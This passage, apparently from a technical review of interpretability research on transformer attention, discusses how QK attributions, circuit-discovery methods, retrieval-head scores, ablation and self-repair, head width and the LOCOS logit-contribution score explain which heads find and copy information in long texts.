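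At the second "Aunt", another small group of heads attends to "Sally" and copies it. Their scores combine two simple rules, one favouring any name and the other names of aunts and uncles. This is looser than textbook induction, in which the key only needs to encode the preceding token.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by intervening on the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads compute their attention scores, so the content available for copying was unchanged. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This is good evidence that the features were necessary for finding "Sally", not just for representing it.

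In a model with 1,024 heads, 3–10% is about 30 to 100 heads, which is a lot for copying one name. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that, without the freezing, later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. So 3–10% is the share of heads that must be changed to stop the behaviour, which may be well above the share that produces it in a normal run.

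Several pairs of features can contribute to a head's attention at once. If the aunt is "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", one pair matches "Mary" with "token after Mary", and another matches the features for aunts' names on the query and key sides. The cross terms between the two pairs are weak, so each pair contributes largely independently to the head's attention to the same word.

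Sometimes which heads attend to a token matters more than the content they move. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, much of the relevant information comes from the token "banana", but one group of heads attends to that token when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the first group's attention to "banana" fell, the second group's rose, and the answer flipped to "No". A method that attributes the answer only to input tokens would have missed most of this mechanism.

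### Naming the chain of components

Researchers have to read QK attributions one link at a time. Other methods are designed to return the whole set of components behind a prediction, and they differ mainly in how they treat the attention score.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) present CD-T in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. The method starts with the difference between a head's output and its average output, and tracks this "relevant" part through the later layers separately from everything else. It then picks the heads with the largest relevant part at the model's output, looks for earlier heads that affect those, and repeats. It can do this for a head at a single position, which is useful in a long text because it shows where the head acted.

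Unlike DePass, CD-T doesn't freeze the attention weights. If the query and key each have a relevant and an irrelevant part, their dot product has four terms. CD-T counts only the product of the two relevant parts as relevant and treats the other three terms as irrelevant.

This works poorly for induction. If CD-T traces the previous-token head at position 1,001, that head's output is part of the key there, but the matching query at position 5,000 comes from the token "Mara" itself. The induction head attends to "Quist" because of the product of an irrelevant query and a relevant key, which CD-T puts in the remainder. CD-T can therefore credit the previous-token head for content that later heads copy from position 1,001, but not for making them attend there.

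CD-T nevertheless recovered known circuits well. On three tasks whose circuits researchers had mapped by hand, its rankings separated the circuit's heads from the others with an average ROC AUC of 97%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. It took seconds, while an older method based on repeated interventions took hours. On the name-completion task, a small fraction of the heads, selected by CD-T, matched the full model's performance, but hand-mapped circuits of the same size did even better. Hsu and colleagues also had to tune settings such as how many heads to pick in each round.

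Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, trace the routes explicitly. Their method, UNPACK, starts from the logit and works backwards, using the attention weights from one normal run. When credit reaches a head, UNPACK first divides it among the positions that the head attended to. It then splits each position's credit into three equal parts:

- The key part goes to the components that wrote the attended position's share of the score.
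- The query part goes to the components that wrote the current position's share of the score.
- The value part goes to the components that wrote the copied content.

The procedure repeats until all the credit reaches the input tokens. In the Mara example, the previous-token head would get credit through the key, the second "Mara" through the query, and "Quist" through the value.

The equal split is a convention, like the fixed half in attention rollout. Chen and colleagues report that other settings gave similar results. Even so, comparing two heads within the key part is more informative than comparing the key part with the value part.

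They tested the labels on 100 name-completion prompts in GPT-2 small. Starting from the known induction heads, they ranked earlier heads by their credit through the key, excluding the first layer. The known previous-token heads appeared in 98% of the traces, with a median rank of 3. The labels are also useful for separating credit through queries from credit through keys. A group of heads that suppresses the repeated name ranked first by credit through the queries of the heads that output the answer, but tenth by credit through those heads' keys. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues had found by intervention.

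| | CD-T | QK attributions and head loadings | UNPACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | a set of heads, optionally at specific positions | feature pairs, and heads linking adjacent layers | chains of components, each step labelled key, query or value |
| Can credit a head for changing a later head's keys | only if it also contributes to the matching query | yes, through the features it writes | yes |
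| Distinguishes support from opposition | no, when ranking heads inside the model | yes | yes |
| Extra training | none | sparse autoencoders | none |

Chen and colleagues left out the first layer because its components got a lot of credit on every prompt, including control prompts in which no name was repeated. The heads that interventions had identified in layers 2–6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts, whereas first-layer components hardly changed. Large credit can therefore reflect a constant that the model always adds. To detect this, researchers need a control prompt that removes the task but changes little else, and for many long texts no such prompt exists.

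All these methods also assume that the head is at least a usable unit of analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights of a whole attention layer into components that can cross the boundaries between heads. The components usually span several heads, and those for attending to the previous token do too, so such a layer may have no single previous-token head to credit.

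### From short prompts to long texts

Most of this evidence comes from very short texts. The name-completion prompts are 14 to 20 tokens long, and in "Aunt Sally" the copied name is fewer than 12 tokens back. Chen and colleagues also tested larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that a component's effect on attention scores predicted the damage from cutting it off. But they used single sentences averaging 40 tokens. Three things could change in longer texts.

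Rotary positions make the attention score depend on distance as well as content. Rotating queries and keys is equivalent to inserting a rotation between W_Q and W_K that depends on the distance t − j, so strictly a head has a different matrix, with different singular vectors, for each distance. Franco and colleagues added rotary positions to their toy model and found that singular vectors could still align with features. Kamath and colleagues note that this positional information isn't in the residual stream, so no pair of features can represent it. If a story has several aunts, for example, a head may well prefer the most recent one. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position in such cases to future work.

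Sparse autoencoders also leave part of the residual stream unexplained, and this error can hide information at each further step back. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues showed that heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature there. They couldn't work out how the model had computed that feature, because error terms obscured the information arriving from other tokens. This problem would probably arise more often when a dependency passes through several relays.

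Competition between positions is probably the most serious problem. All these methods split scores, but softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on every other token's score as well. Suppose the right token scores exactly 8 points higher than each of the others. It gets 99.5% of the attention among 15 other tokens, 37% among 5,000 and 3% among 100,000, even though the split of its score is identical in all three cases. To get 90% of the attention, it would need a lead of 4.9 points among 15 others, 10.7 among 5,000 and 13.7 among 100,000.

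Explaining attention in a long text therefore also means explaining why thousands of other tokens scored low. QK attributions cover those tokens too, including the negative terms that lower their scores. But Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the ones that matter, so they had to look for them by hand.

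## Retrieval heads: the heads that copy from distant text

QK attributions explain one head's attention in one prompt, usually a short one. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed every head in a model, using texts of up to 50,000 tokens. They ran needle-in-a-haystack tests and counted how often each head attended to the word in the needle that the model was copying at that moment. In every model they tested, a small share of heads did this regularly. They called these retrieval heads and found that masking them made the models fail to retrieve the needle.

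Other researchers have since used the term "retrieval head" for heads that pass different tests. In DuoAttention, a method for saving memory, a head qualifies if restricting it to streaming attention changes the model's output.

### The retrieval score

In Wu and colleagues' prompts, the model has to answer by repeating the needle. Each time the model generates a token, a head counts as having copied it if two conditions hold:

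1. The generated token occurs in the needle.
2. The position with the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds that same token.

The head's score for the prompt is the share of the needle that it copied:

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

Suppose the needle is "Mara hid the spare key in her grandmother's old cellar", with one token per word, and the model repeats it correctly. An invented head attends as follows:

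| Generated token | Where the head's largest weight falls | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| Mara, hid, spare, key, grandmother's, old, cellar | the same word in the needle | yes |
| the | the opening marker | no |
| in | "key" in the needle | no |
| her | "her" in an unrelated paragraph | no |

The head copied 7 of the 10 tokens, so its score is 0.7. Its final score is the average over all prompts.

The score counts only the position with the largest attention weight. If a head gives 0.41 of its attention to the opening marker and 0.40 to "cellar", its attention to "cellar" doesn't count. A weight of 0.05 on "cellar" counts in full if every other weight is smaller. Many heads give most of their attention to a sink, so the score probably misses some that use the rest to read the needle.

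The score also doesn't measure what the head writes. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) found that, in models that process images, only 35 to 47 of the 100 heads that best pointed to the right image were also among the 100 that best wrote information about it. And because the generated token must match the attended one, a head gets no credit for retrieving a fact that the model then rephrases.

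Wu and colleagues distinguish retrieval heads from induction heads, but their score can't always separate the two. Once the model has written "Mara hid the", an induction head would attend to "spare", the word that followed the same phrase in the needle, which meets both of the score's conditions. Only the first word or two of the answer really depend on the question.

### How many heads pass

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, combining three needles with 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and 10 depths per length. They checked by hand that the model couldn't answer from memory. They count a head as a retrieval head if its average score is at least 0.1.

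The test sets no minimum distance between the needle and the question, so the two are close together when the needle is near the end of a 1,000-token text. Later studies often use shorter texts. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) ran Wu and colleagues' published script on texts of up to 5,000 tokens. They say Wu and colleagues recommend this setting because the scores settle after a few samples. Heads found this way may well work at 50,000 tokens, but the detection test doesn't show that they do.

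Wu and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. Only about 3–6% of heads (roughly 30 to 60 in a model with 1,024 heads) passed, and between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero.

Heads that meet the threshold can behave very differently. A head that copies one token of a ten-token needle in every test scores 0.1, and so does a head that copies the whole needle in a tenth of the tests. To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues also measured activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. It is 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second. Twelve heads had an activation frequency of 1 in a version of Llama-2-7B with its context extended to 80,000 tokens, as did 36 heads in a version of Yi-6B extended to 200,000 tokens.

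The scores barely changed with further training. The correlation across heads between a base model and its variants was above 0.8, whether the variant had been trained on longer texts, tuned for chat or converted to a mixture of experts. Llama-2-7B was pretrained on texts of at most 4,000 tokens, and its 80,000-token version uses largely the same heads. So training on long texts seems to extend the range of existing retrieval heads more than it creates new ones.

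The correlation between model families was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different pretraining recipes. It would probably be low even with the same recipe, because the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary and there is no particular reason to expect head 5 in one model to resemble head 5 in another.

### Masking the retrieval heads

To find out whether the models need these heads, Wu and colleagues masked them in order of score and tested the models on new needles. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model's score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered the scores much less.

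Masking more heads changed the kind of error. At first the answers were incomplete. In one test, the needle recommended a sunny-day sandwich in Dolores Park as the top activity in San Francisco, and a partly masked model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With more heads masked, the model produced fluent answers that weren't in the text, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Unmasked models sometimes did this too, and in those cases the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text.

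*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer models with a simpler detection test. The test measures how often a head's largest attention weight falls anywhere on the needle when the model starts its answer. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model, 87 of the 1,024 heads passed. Masking them lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, while masking 87 random heads had no effect.

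That ablation result is very clear, but it doesn't make the list of heads definitive. Bayram also ranked the heads by a stricter score, their attention to the needle while the model writes out the correct answer, and compared equally long lists from the two scores. The overlap, meaning the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 47% in OLMo-2 and 22% in Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B, that means only about 36% of the heads on each list are also on the other.

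Bayram also tested which part of a retrieval head does the matching. With rotary position embeddings, some entries of the queries and keys rotate quickly with distance and others slowly. The slow ones still distinguish positions over long distances. Zeroing the slowest 32 of the 128 entries in the retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random entries lowered it only to 98%. Zeroing the slowest entries in other heads in the same layers had no effect. Retrieval therefore seems to depend on a fairly small part of each retrieval head.

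#### Document questions and step-by-step reasoning

Needle tests are artificial, so Wu and colleagues also tried more realistic tasks with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They had GPT-4 write questions about paragraphs from news articles too recent to be in Mistral's training data. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1%, presumably for a smaller and a larger number of heads, while masking random heads made no significant difference. The drops are smaller than on needle tests, perhaps because some of these answers need less exact copying or because other heads contribute more.

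Wu and colleagues also tested exam questions, multi-step factual questions and school maths problems. When the model had to answer immediately, masking either kind of head made little difference. When it reasoned step by step, masking retrieval heads hurt performance considerably, and the model often overlooked information in the question. They explain that each reasoning step has to refer back to the question or to earlier steps. That is plausible, but a model this small probably solves few of the maths problems without intermediate steps, so masking may have made little difference to its immediate answers because their accuracy was already low.

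School maths problems are only a few sentences long. If the same heads matter there, they copy needed tokens from any distance and aren't specialised for long ones. In a needle test, the needed tokens happen to be far away.

### A different set at every token

An average over 600 tests doesn't show which heads copy a given token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the two conditions to each token separately, counting a head as active or inactive at each step. Their needles were random strings of letters and digits, so no model could have memorised them.

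In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active per step on average, with a standard deviation of almost 8, and 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at least once. Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 highest-scoring heads and found an average overlap of 0.35 on the measure Bayram used. They conclude that a fixed list misses much of what happens at individual steps.

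The overlap figures are easy to misread, because they depend on the sizes of the two sets. If 13 heads are active and all of them are among the top 100, the overlap is still only 13/100 = 0.13. The last column of this table gives that upper limit for each model:

| Model | Heads active per step | Heads ever active | Overlap with top 20 | Overlap with top 100 | Highest possible overlap with top 100 |
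|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 of 1,024 | 238 | 0.35 | 0.124 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 of 672 | 149 | 0.31 | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 of 1,152 | 415 | 0.46 | 0.180 | 0.202 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 of 1,600 | 172 | 0.21 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 of 768 | 176 | 0.18 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

The overlap figures of 0.35 and 0.12 imply that a longer fixed list includes most of the active heads, although Lin and colleagues take the decline as evidence that it leaves most of them out. In Llama-3.1-8B, an overlap of 0.124 is possible only if the top 100 heads include at least 95% of the active heads on average. The other 138 or more heads that were ever active account for at most 5%. Even the top 20 includes at least 7 of the 13 heads active at a typical step.

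The active set changes a lot within that pool. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap from one token to the next was 0.28, so roughly 6 of the 13 active heads stay active. Some of this turnover probably comes from the all-or-nothing test. A head with 0.40 of its attention on a sink switches from active to inactive when its weight on the right token falls from 0.41 to 0.39.

#### Masking whichever heads are active

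Lin and colleagues then tested whether the heads active at a given step matter more than those on the fixed list. For every token, they ran the model twice:

1. They ran it normally, noted which heads were active, and discarded the token it produced.
2. They masked those heads and ran the model again to generate the token they kept.

For comparison, they masked the same number of heads on average, chosen either from the top of the fixed list or at random. Masking the active heads did by far the most damage in Llama-3.1-8B. The result was similar on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. There, they counted a head as active if enough of its attention went to the supporting facts.

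At every step, this test masks the heads that attend most to the token the model is about to write, so it selects heads by the same behaviour it removes. A fixed list of the same length would probably do less damage, because it leaves some of those heads unmasked and masks others that were inactive anyway. Over a whole answer, the step-by-step method can also mask far more than 13 different heads.

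The scoring makes the difference look even bigger because one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. If masking left each token with a 95% chance of being right, an answer of 20 tokens would be fully correct only 36% of the time.

The experiment confirms that attending to the right token matters for writing it. But to show that the choice of heads has to change at every step, the heads should be chosen without looking at the attention that the test removes. Lin and colleagues come closer to this in a separate experiment on HotpotQA, where they trained a small network to predict the five most useful heads from the model's internal state, and then let the model read only the passages those heads attended to. Choosing heads at each step seems to help, but not by much. In Llama-3.1-8B, it gave an F1 score of 0.559, compared with 0.510 for five fixed heads. The gains in three other models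 were below 0.02, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better by 0.04.

### When other heads take over

Lin and colleagues also masked increasing numbers of active heads on texts of 5,000 tokens and looked for heads that became active only after the masking. When they masked five or more, an average of 4.5 to 7 heads from the fixed top 20 became active as replacements. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20 heads. The averages use the highest number of replacements at any step of each answer, so they show how much the model can compensate at best, not how much it usually does.

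This is an example of self-repair, in which the rest of the model makes up for part of a missing component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described it for whole attention layers: after the ablation of one layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

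Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token. Without compensation or other indirect effects, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the logit even rose when they removed a helpful head.

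#### Where the repair comes from

Some self-repair after ablation comes from backup heads. In the name-completion task, certain heads copy the right name, and others in later layers start copying it only if the first group is ablated. On more varied text, though, the backup heads sometimes copy names without ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same task, that the earliest one does it, and that the later ones respond to whether it still needs doing. They call this speculative, and note that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired.

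Repair can also come from components that counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit then falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

Even the normalisation step before the logits produces some repair. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. Normalisation then scales up everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

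change in logit = (r − 1) × old logit + r × change in direct contribution

where r is the length of the residual stream before the ablation divided by its length afterwards. With an old logit of 15, r = 1.02 and a direct contribution of 0.5, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in length is enough to hide more than half of the head's contribution. They estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average, but stress how rough this figure is. Zero ablation affects the length most, so they recommend avoiding it or keeping the normalisation factor fixed.

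#### Repair after removing retrieval heads

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these effects for retrieval heads in the name-completion task. They adapted Wu and colleagues' score to the task's short prompts and zeroed the outputs of the heads that passed. Then they split the result into parts:

remaining damage = direct contribution removed − release − backup − normalisation

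All the terms are in logits and refer to the right name's lead over the wrong one. Release is the change in the contribution of heads that normally suppress the predicted name and have less to suppress after the ablation. Backup is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and feed-forward networks.

Removing ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL led to self-repair that restored 0.97 logits. Backup contributed 0.51 of this, release 0.32 and normalisation 0.14.

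They then compared six Pythia models after removing heads with a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. They repeated the ablation while holding the main backup and suppression heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the right name's lead | Fall with compensating heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
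| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.464 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.905 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

The retrieval heads have a large effect in every model when the other heads are held fixed. In the three smallest models, removing the retrieval heads without holding the others fixed slightly increased the right name's lead. That result alone would suggest that the retrieval heads were useless or mildly harmful.

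The larger models showed less self-repair, partly because they suppress the right name less to begin with, so there is less suppression to lift when a head is ablated. Ablation may therefore be a better guide to a head's role in large models than in small ones. But the largest model tested has 12 billion parameters, the prompts are a sentence or two long, and nobody has made the same measurements for a needle 50,000 tokens away.

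#### Why removing one head can show so little

Self-repair makes a head look less important than it was in the normal run. Redundancy among retrieval heads adds to this problem, even when no other head compensates for the loss. Suppose 13 active heads each add 0.5 to the logit of the right token, which leads the next-best token by 3. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 2.5, so the answer doesn't change, and none of the heads seems to matter if we measure only accuracy. Removing seven puts the right token 0.5 behind, and the answer is wrong. If later heads also make up for part of the loss, it takes even more removals to change the answer.

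Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring logits instead of accuracy and by removing heads in groups. But, as with the two heads behind induction, removing a group doesn't show how much each head in it contributed.

Retrieval is also spread over more heads in some models than in others. Ma and Okazaki found that a few heads in Llama-3.1-8B had much higher scores than the rest, while the scores in Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B were more evenly distributed. They also trained the model to prefer its normal answer over the one it generated to the same prompt with the retrieval heads masked.

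On HELMET, a varied set of long-text tasks, this improved Llama-3.1-8B by 2.28 points at 128,000 tokens. Masking the same number of other heads to generate the bad answers improved it by 0.79. Qwen3-8B improved by 0.89, slightly less than the 1.13 it gained when the masked heads were random. Ma and Okazaki think that the unmasked heads in Qwen3-8B compensate for the masked ones, so the good and bad answers differ too little to teach the model much. This fits the score distributions, but they didn't test it directly.

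### Retrieval depends on more than these heads

A head can find the right text even when the model gets the answer wrong. In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a long list of links between nodes and asked it to follow a path from one node to another. Each step required finding one link in the list. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%.

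Ye and colleagues define retrieval heads by how much attention they give to relevant passages in realistic questions, without requiring an exact copy. In most steps, these heads still ranked the right link among the top 5%, even on the longest lists. But the attention it received fell sharply, as expected when softmax divides attention among more tokens.

They then used the retrieval heads to pick out the most relevant tokens and raised the attention scores of those tokens in every head. This required no training and improved Qwen3-8B's results on two long-text benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms. So the retrieval heads were already identifying relevant tokens, and the model wasn't making full use of that information.

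#### Wider heads

The number of retrieval heads is also a poor guide to how well a model retrieves. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi trained models from scratch with the same number of parameters but divided their attention layers into either many narrow heads or a few wide ones. In the models with 0.6 billion parameters, 6 of the 24 layers could attend to the whole text, and the others could attend only to the latest 512 tokens. Each full-attention layer had 16 heads of width 128, 8 of width 256 or 4 of width 512, where width is the number of entries in a query, key or value vector.

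After pretraining on texts of 4,096 tokens, they trained the models further on texts of 262,144 tokens. They did this once normally and once with W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O frozen in every layer. The table gives averages over three runs. The scores come from RULER, at lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens:

| Head width | Full-attention heads | Retrieval heads | Share | RULER score after normal training | Gain with attention matrices frozen | Further gain from training them |
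|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 31.25 | −0.01 | 2.19 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 35.46 | 3.97 | 1.85 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 41.21 | 7.35 | 2.32 |

Widening the heads increased the proportion that counted as retrieval heads under Wu and colleagues' threshold of 0.1, but not the number. Because each head is larger, the widest configuration still uses about 3.6 times as many query entries for retrieval as the narrowest. The 3-billion-parameter models scored 35.93, 36.72 and 50.93, in a single run each.

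The extra width seems to help mainly with finding the right token. In two further models with eight heads per full-attention layer, Tokui and colleagues widened only the queries and keys in one and only the values in the other. The model with wide queries and keys scored 37.78, while the one with wide values scored 31.28, about the same as the model with narrow heads throughout.

#### What training with frozen attention shows

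Most surprisingly, retrieval improved by 3.97 and 7.35 points in the models with wider heads even though the heads' own matrices were frozen. Training the matrices as well added only about 2 points at any width.

The attention maps could still change, because queries and keys depend on the residual stream as well as on W_Q and W_K. The embeddings and feed-forward networks that write to the residual stream were still changing, and the factors that rescale each query and key were too. In the models with the narrowest heads, the average number of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7 during the further training, whether or not the matrices were frozen. A head can therefore become a retrieval head without any change to the matrices that define its QK and OV circuits.

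The gains, including the value of −0.01, are relative to pretrained models whose attention scores Tokui and colleagues had multiplied by a factor that grows with position, reaching about 1.5 at the end of the longest texts. This scaling counteracts the dilution of attention and improves retrieval without training, so the −0.01 doesn't mean that the narrow-headed models learned nothing. Relative to the pretrained models without this scaling, the gains with frozen matrices are about 10.2, 15.8 and 15.4 points. Wide heads still benefit more than the narrowest ones, but the difference between widths of 256 and 512 disappears.

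The runs also varied a lot. At width 128, the three results behind the average of −0.01 were −5.1, 7.1 and −2.0. At width 512 they were 11.0, 9.4 and 1.6. Three runs per width are enough to suggest a trend but not to estimate its size precisely.

Masking shows that retrieved information passes through certain heads, which is good evidence that the model needs them, but not that the ability to retrieve is stored in them. If training the embeddings and feed-forward networks improves retrieval while the attention matrices are frozen, those components also contribute, by making the right token easier to find or by making better use of what the heads copy. Among the nine normally trained runs with 0.6 billion parameters, the model with the best score, 47.28, had only 4 retrieval heads, while the model with the worst, 25.50, had 9.

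## Scoring heads by what they write

Wu and colleagues' retrieval score credits a head only when the token it attends to is also the token the model writes, so it misses heads that attend to one token and help the model write a different one. In July 2026, Gema and colleagues proposed Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), which instead measures how much a head's output raises the logit of the right answer.

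In Gema and colleagues' example, a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character has been to France. Head A gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but adds about 0 to the "Yuki" logit, because the vector it writes is at right angles to the output direction for "Yuki". Head B gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the logit. Head A therefore ranks higher by attention, while head B ranks higher under LOCOS. The numbers are illustrative.

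### Retrieval without shared words

The example is modelled on NoLiMa, a needle-in-a-haystack benchmark from Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025). In an ordinary needle test, the question repeats words from the needle, so the model can find it by matching, which researchers call literal retrieval. NoLiMa tests non-literal retrieval, where the question and needle share no words and the model has to link the two through a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in France.

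In NoLiMa, the needle contains the answer, "Yuki". Only the link between question and needle is non-literal, and the last step can still be copying. Gema and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they describe the model as synthesising an answer that may share no words with the needle. Head B can get "Yuki" from the position of "Eiffel Tower" because the name comes earlier in the sentence, so earlier heads can already have moved it into the residual stream there.

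### The score

LOCOS starts from the direct logit contribution of each position j through a head, a(t,j) × [u(y) · W_O v(j)], where y is the right answer token. It adds up the contributions from the needle and compares them with the rest of the text. The rest is much longer, so LOCOS scales its total down to the length of the needle:

needle part = sum of the contributions from the m needle positions

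other part = m / (N − m) × sum of the contributions from the other N − m positions

LOCOS score = average of (needle part − other part) over all correct answer tokens

In another illustrative example, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text adds 4.7 to the logit for "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total. Scaled to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the difference is about 4.5. The head scores highly even though over 90% of its direct contribution comes from outside the needle, because the score measures how much more a needle token contributes than an average token.

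The scaling also makes attention sinks nearly harmless. Even if the opening marker added 10 to the logit, it would lower the score by only 0.04.

### Ablating the top heads

Gema and colleagues scored every head in six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion. They used texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and only the trials that the model answered correctly. They then ablated the highest-scoring heads by replacing each head's query with its average, and tested the models on 800 other NoLiMa trials.

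They measured performance with ROUGE-L, the length of the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that the output and the reference answer share in the same order, divided by the length of the reference. A one-word name scores 1 if it appears in the output and 0 if it doesn't, so Qwen3-8B's normal score of 0.401 should mean that it found the right name in roughly 40% of trials.

| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | 5 heads | 50 heads |
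|---|---|---|
| Highest LOCOS scores | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Highest copying scores, from ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Highest copying scores, from NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Fifty heads are about 4% of the model's 1,152. Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. In the other models, ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads also brought the score close to zero, except in Qwen3-32B, where it fell to 0.077.

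The copying score works particularly badly on NoLiMa itself. The best head's score fell from 0.97 on ordinary needle tests to 0.03 on NoLiMa, which Gema and colleagues attribute to heads attending to words other than the answer. Some of the drop may come from how the score is calculated, because Wu and colleagues divide by the length of the whole needle, and in NoLiMa the model writes only the name. If Gema and colleagues kept that division, a head that perfectly copied a one-token name from a 12-token needle would score 0.08.

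### What reading the output adds

Unlike the copying score, LOCOS takes account of what the head writes and compares the needle with the rest of the text. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gema and colleagues built a control that makes the same comparison using only attention weights. In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 heads chosen by the control left a NoLiMa score of 0.148, compared with 0.337 for the copying score and 0.000 for LOCOS. More than half of LOCOS's improvement over the copying score (0.189 of 0.337) was therefore possible without using what the heads write. The remaining 0.148 could understate the value of including that information, since scores can't go below zero.

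The advantage was larger in Qwen3-32B (0.077 against 0.346), and LOCOS also did better in Gemma-3-12B. The two methods did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

In Gemma-3-27B, the control did better. Ablating the control's top 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, while ablating LOCOS's top 20 lowered it only to 0.369. The control also did better when 50 heads were ablated. Gema and colleagues conclude that scoring heads by what they write mainly makes the selection more reliable across models. That seems fair, but because the control clearly did better in one of the six models, someone studying a new model would be wise to try both methods.

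### The circularity objection

LOCOS selects heads because they raise the answer's logit, so it is no surprise that ablating them lowers it. Ablating any heads that contribute strongly to the answer might have the same effect, whether or not those heads retrieve anything.

Gema and colleagues respond by ablating the heads with the lowest scores, which they say also contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but from text outside the needle. If the objection were right, ablating these heads should do similar damage, but it did no more damage than ablating random heads.

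This control is weaker than it looks, because a head can also get a negative score by lowering the logit for "Yuki" when it attends to the needle. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies a head that works against copying in this way. Such a head gets a negative score much more easily than one whose score is pushed below zero by text outside the needle. In the 3,000-token example, that text would have to contribute more than 249 times as much as the needle. Ablating heads that suppress copying should leave the right answer intact or even make it more likely, so a harmless ablation is weak evidence about circularity.

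The distribution of scores also makes it doubtful that the lowest 50 heads matter as much to the answer as the highest 50, since a few heads have large positive scores and most are close to zero. The ablation may also leave much of some heads' output intact, because replacing the query changes where a head attends but not what it writes from each position. A head that gathers small contributions from all over the text could keep most of them.

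#### Recall and arithmetic

Better evidence comes from tasks that don't require finding anything in a text. Gema and colleagues tested the ablated models on naming the country a city belongs to, answering 100 popular trivia questions, and doing simple sums such as 47 + 23. Accuracy stayed near its normal level. This suggests that LOCOS doesn't merely find heads that promote whatever the model is about to output, because ablating such heads should damage these answers too.

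They summarise the contrast as

dissociation = relative drop in ROUGE-L − relative drop in accuracy on the other tasks

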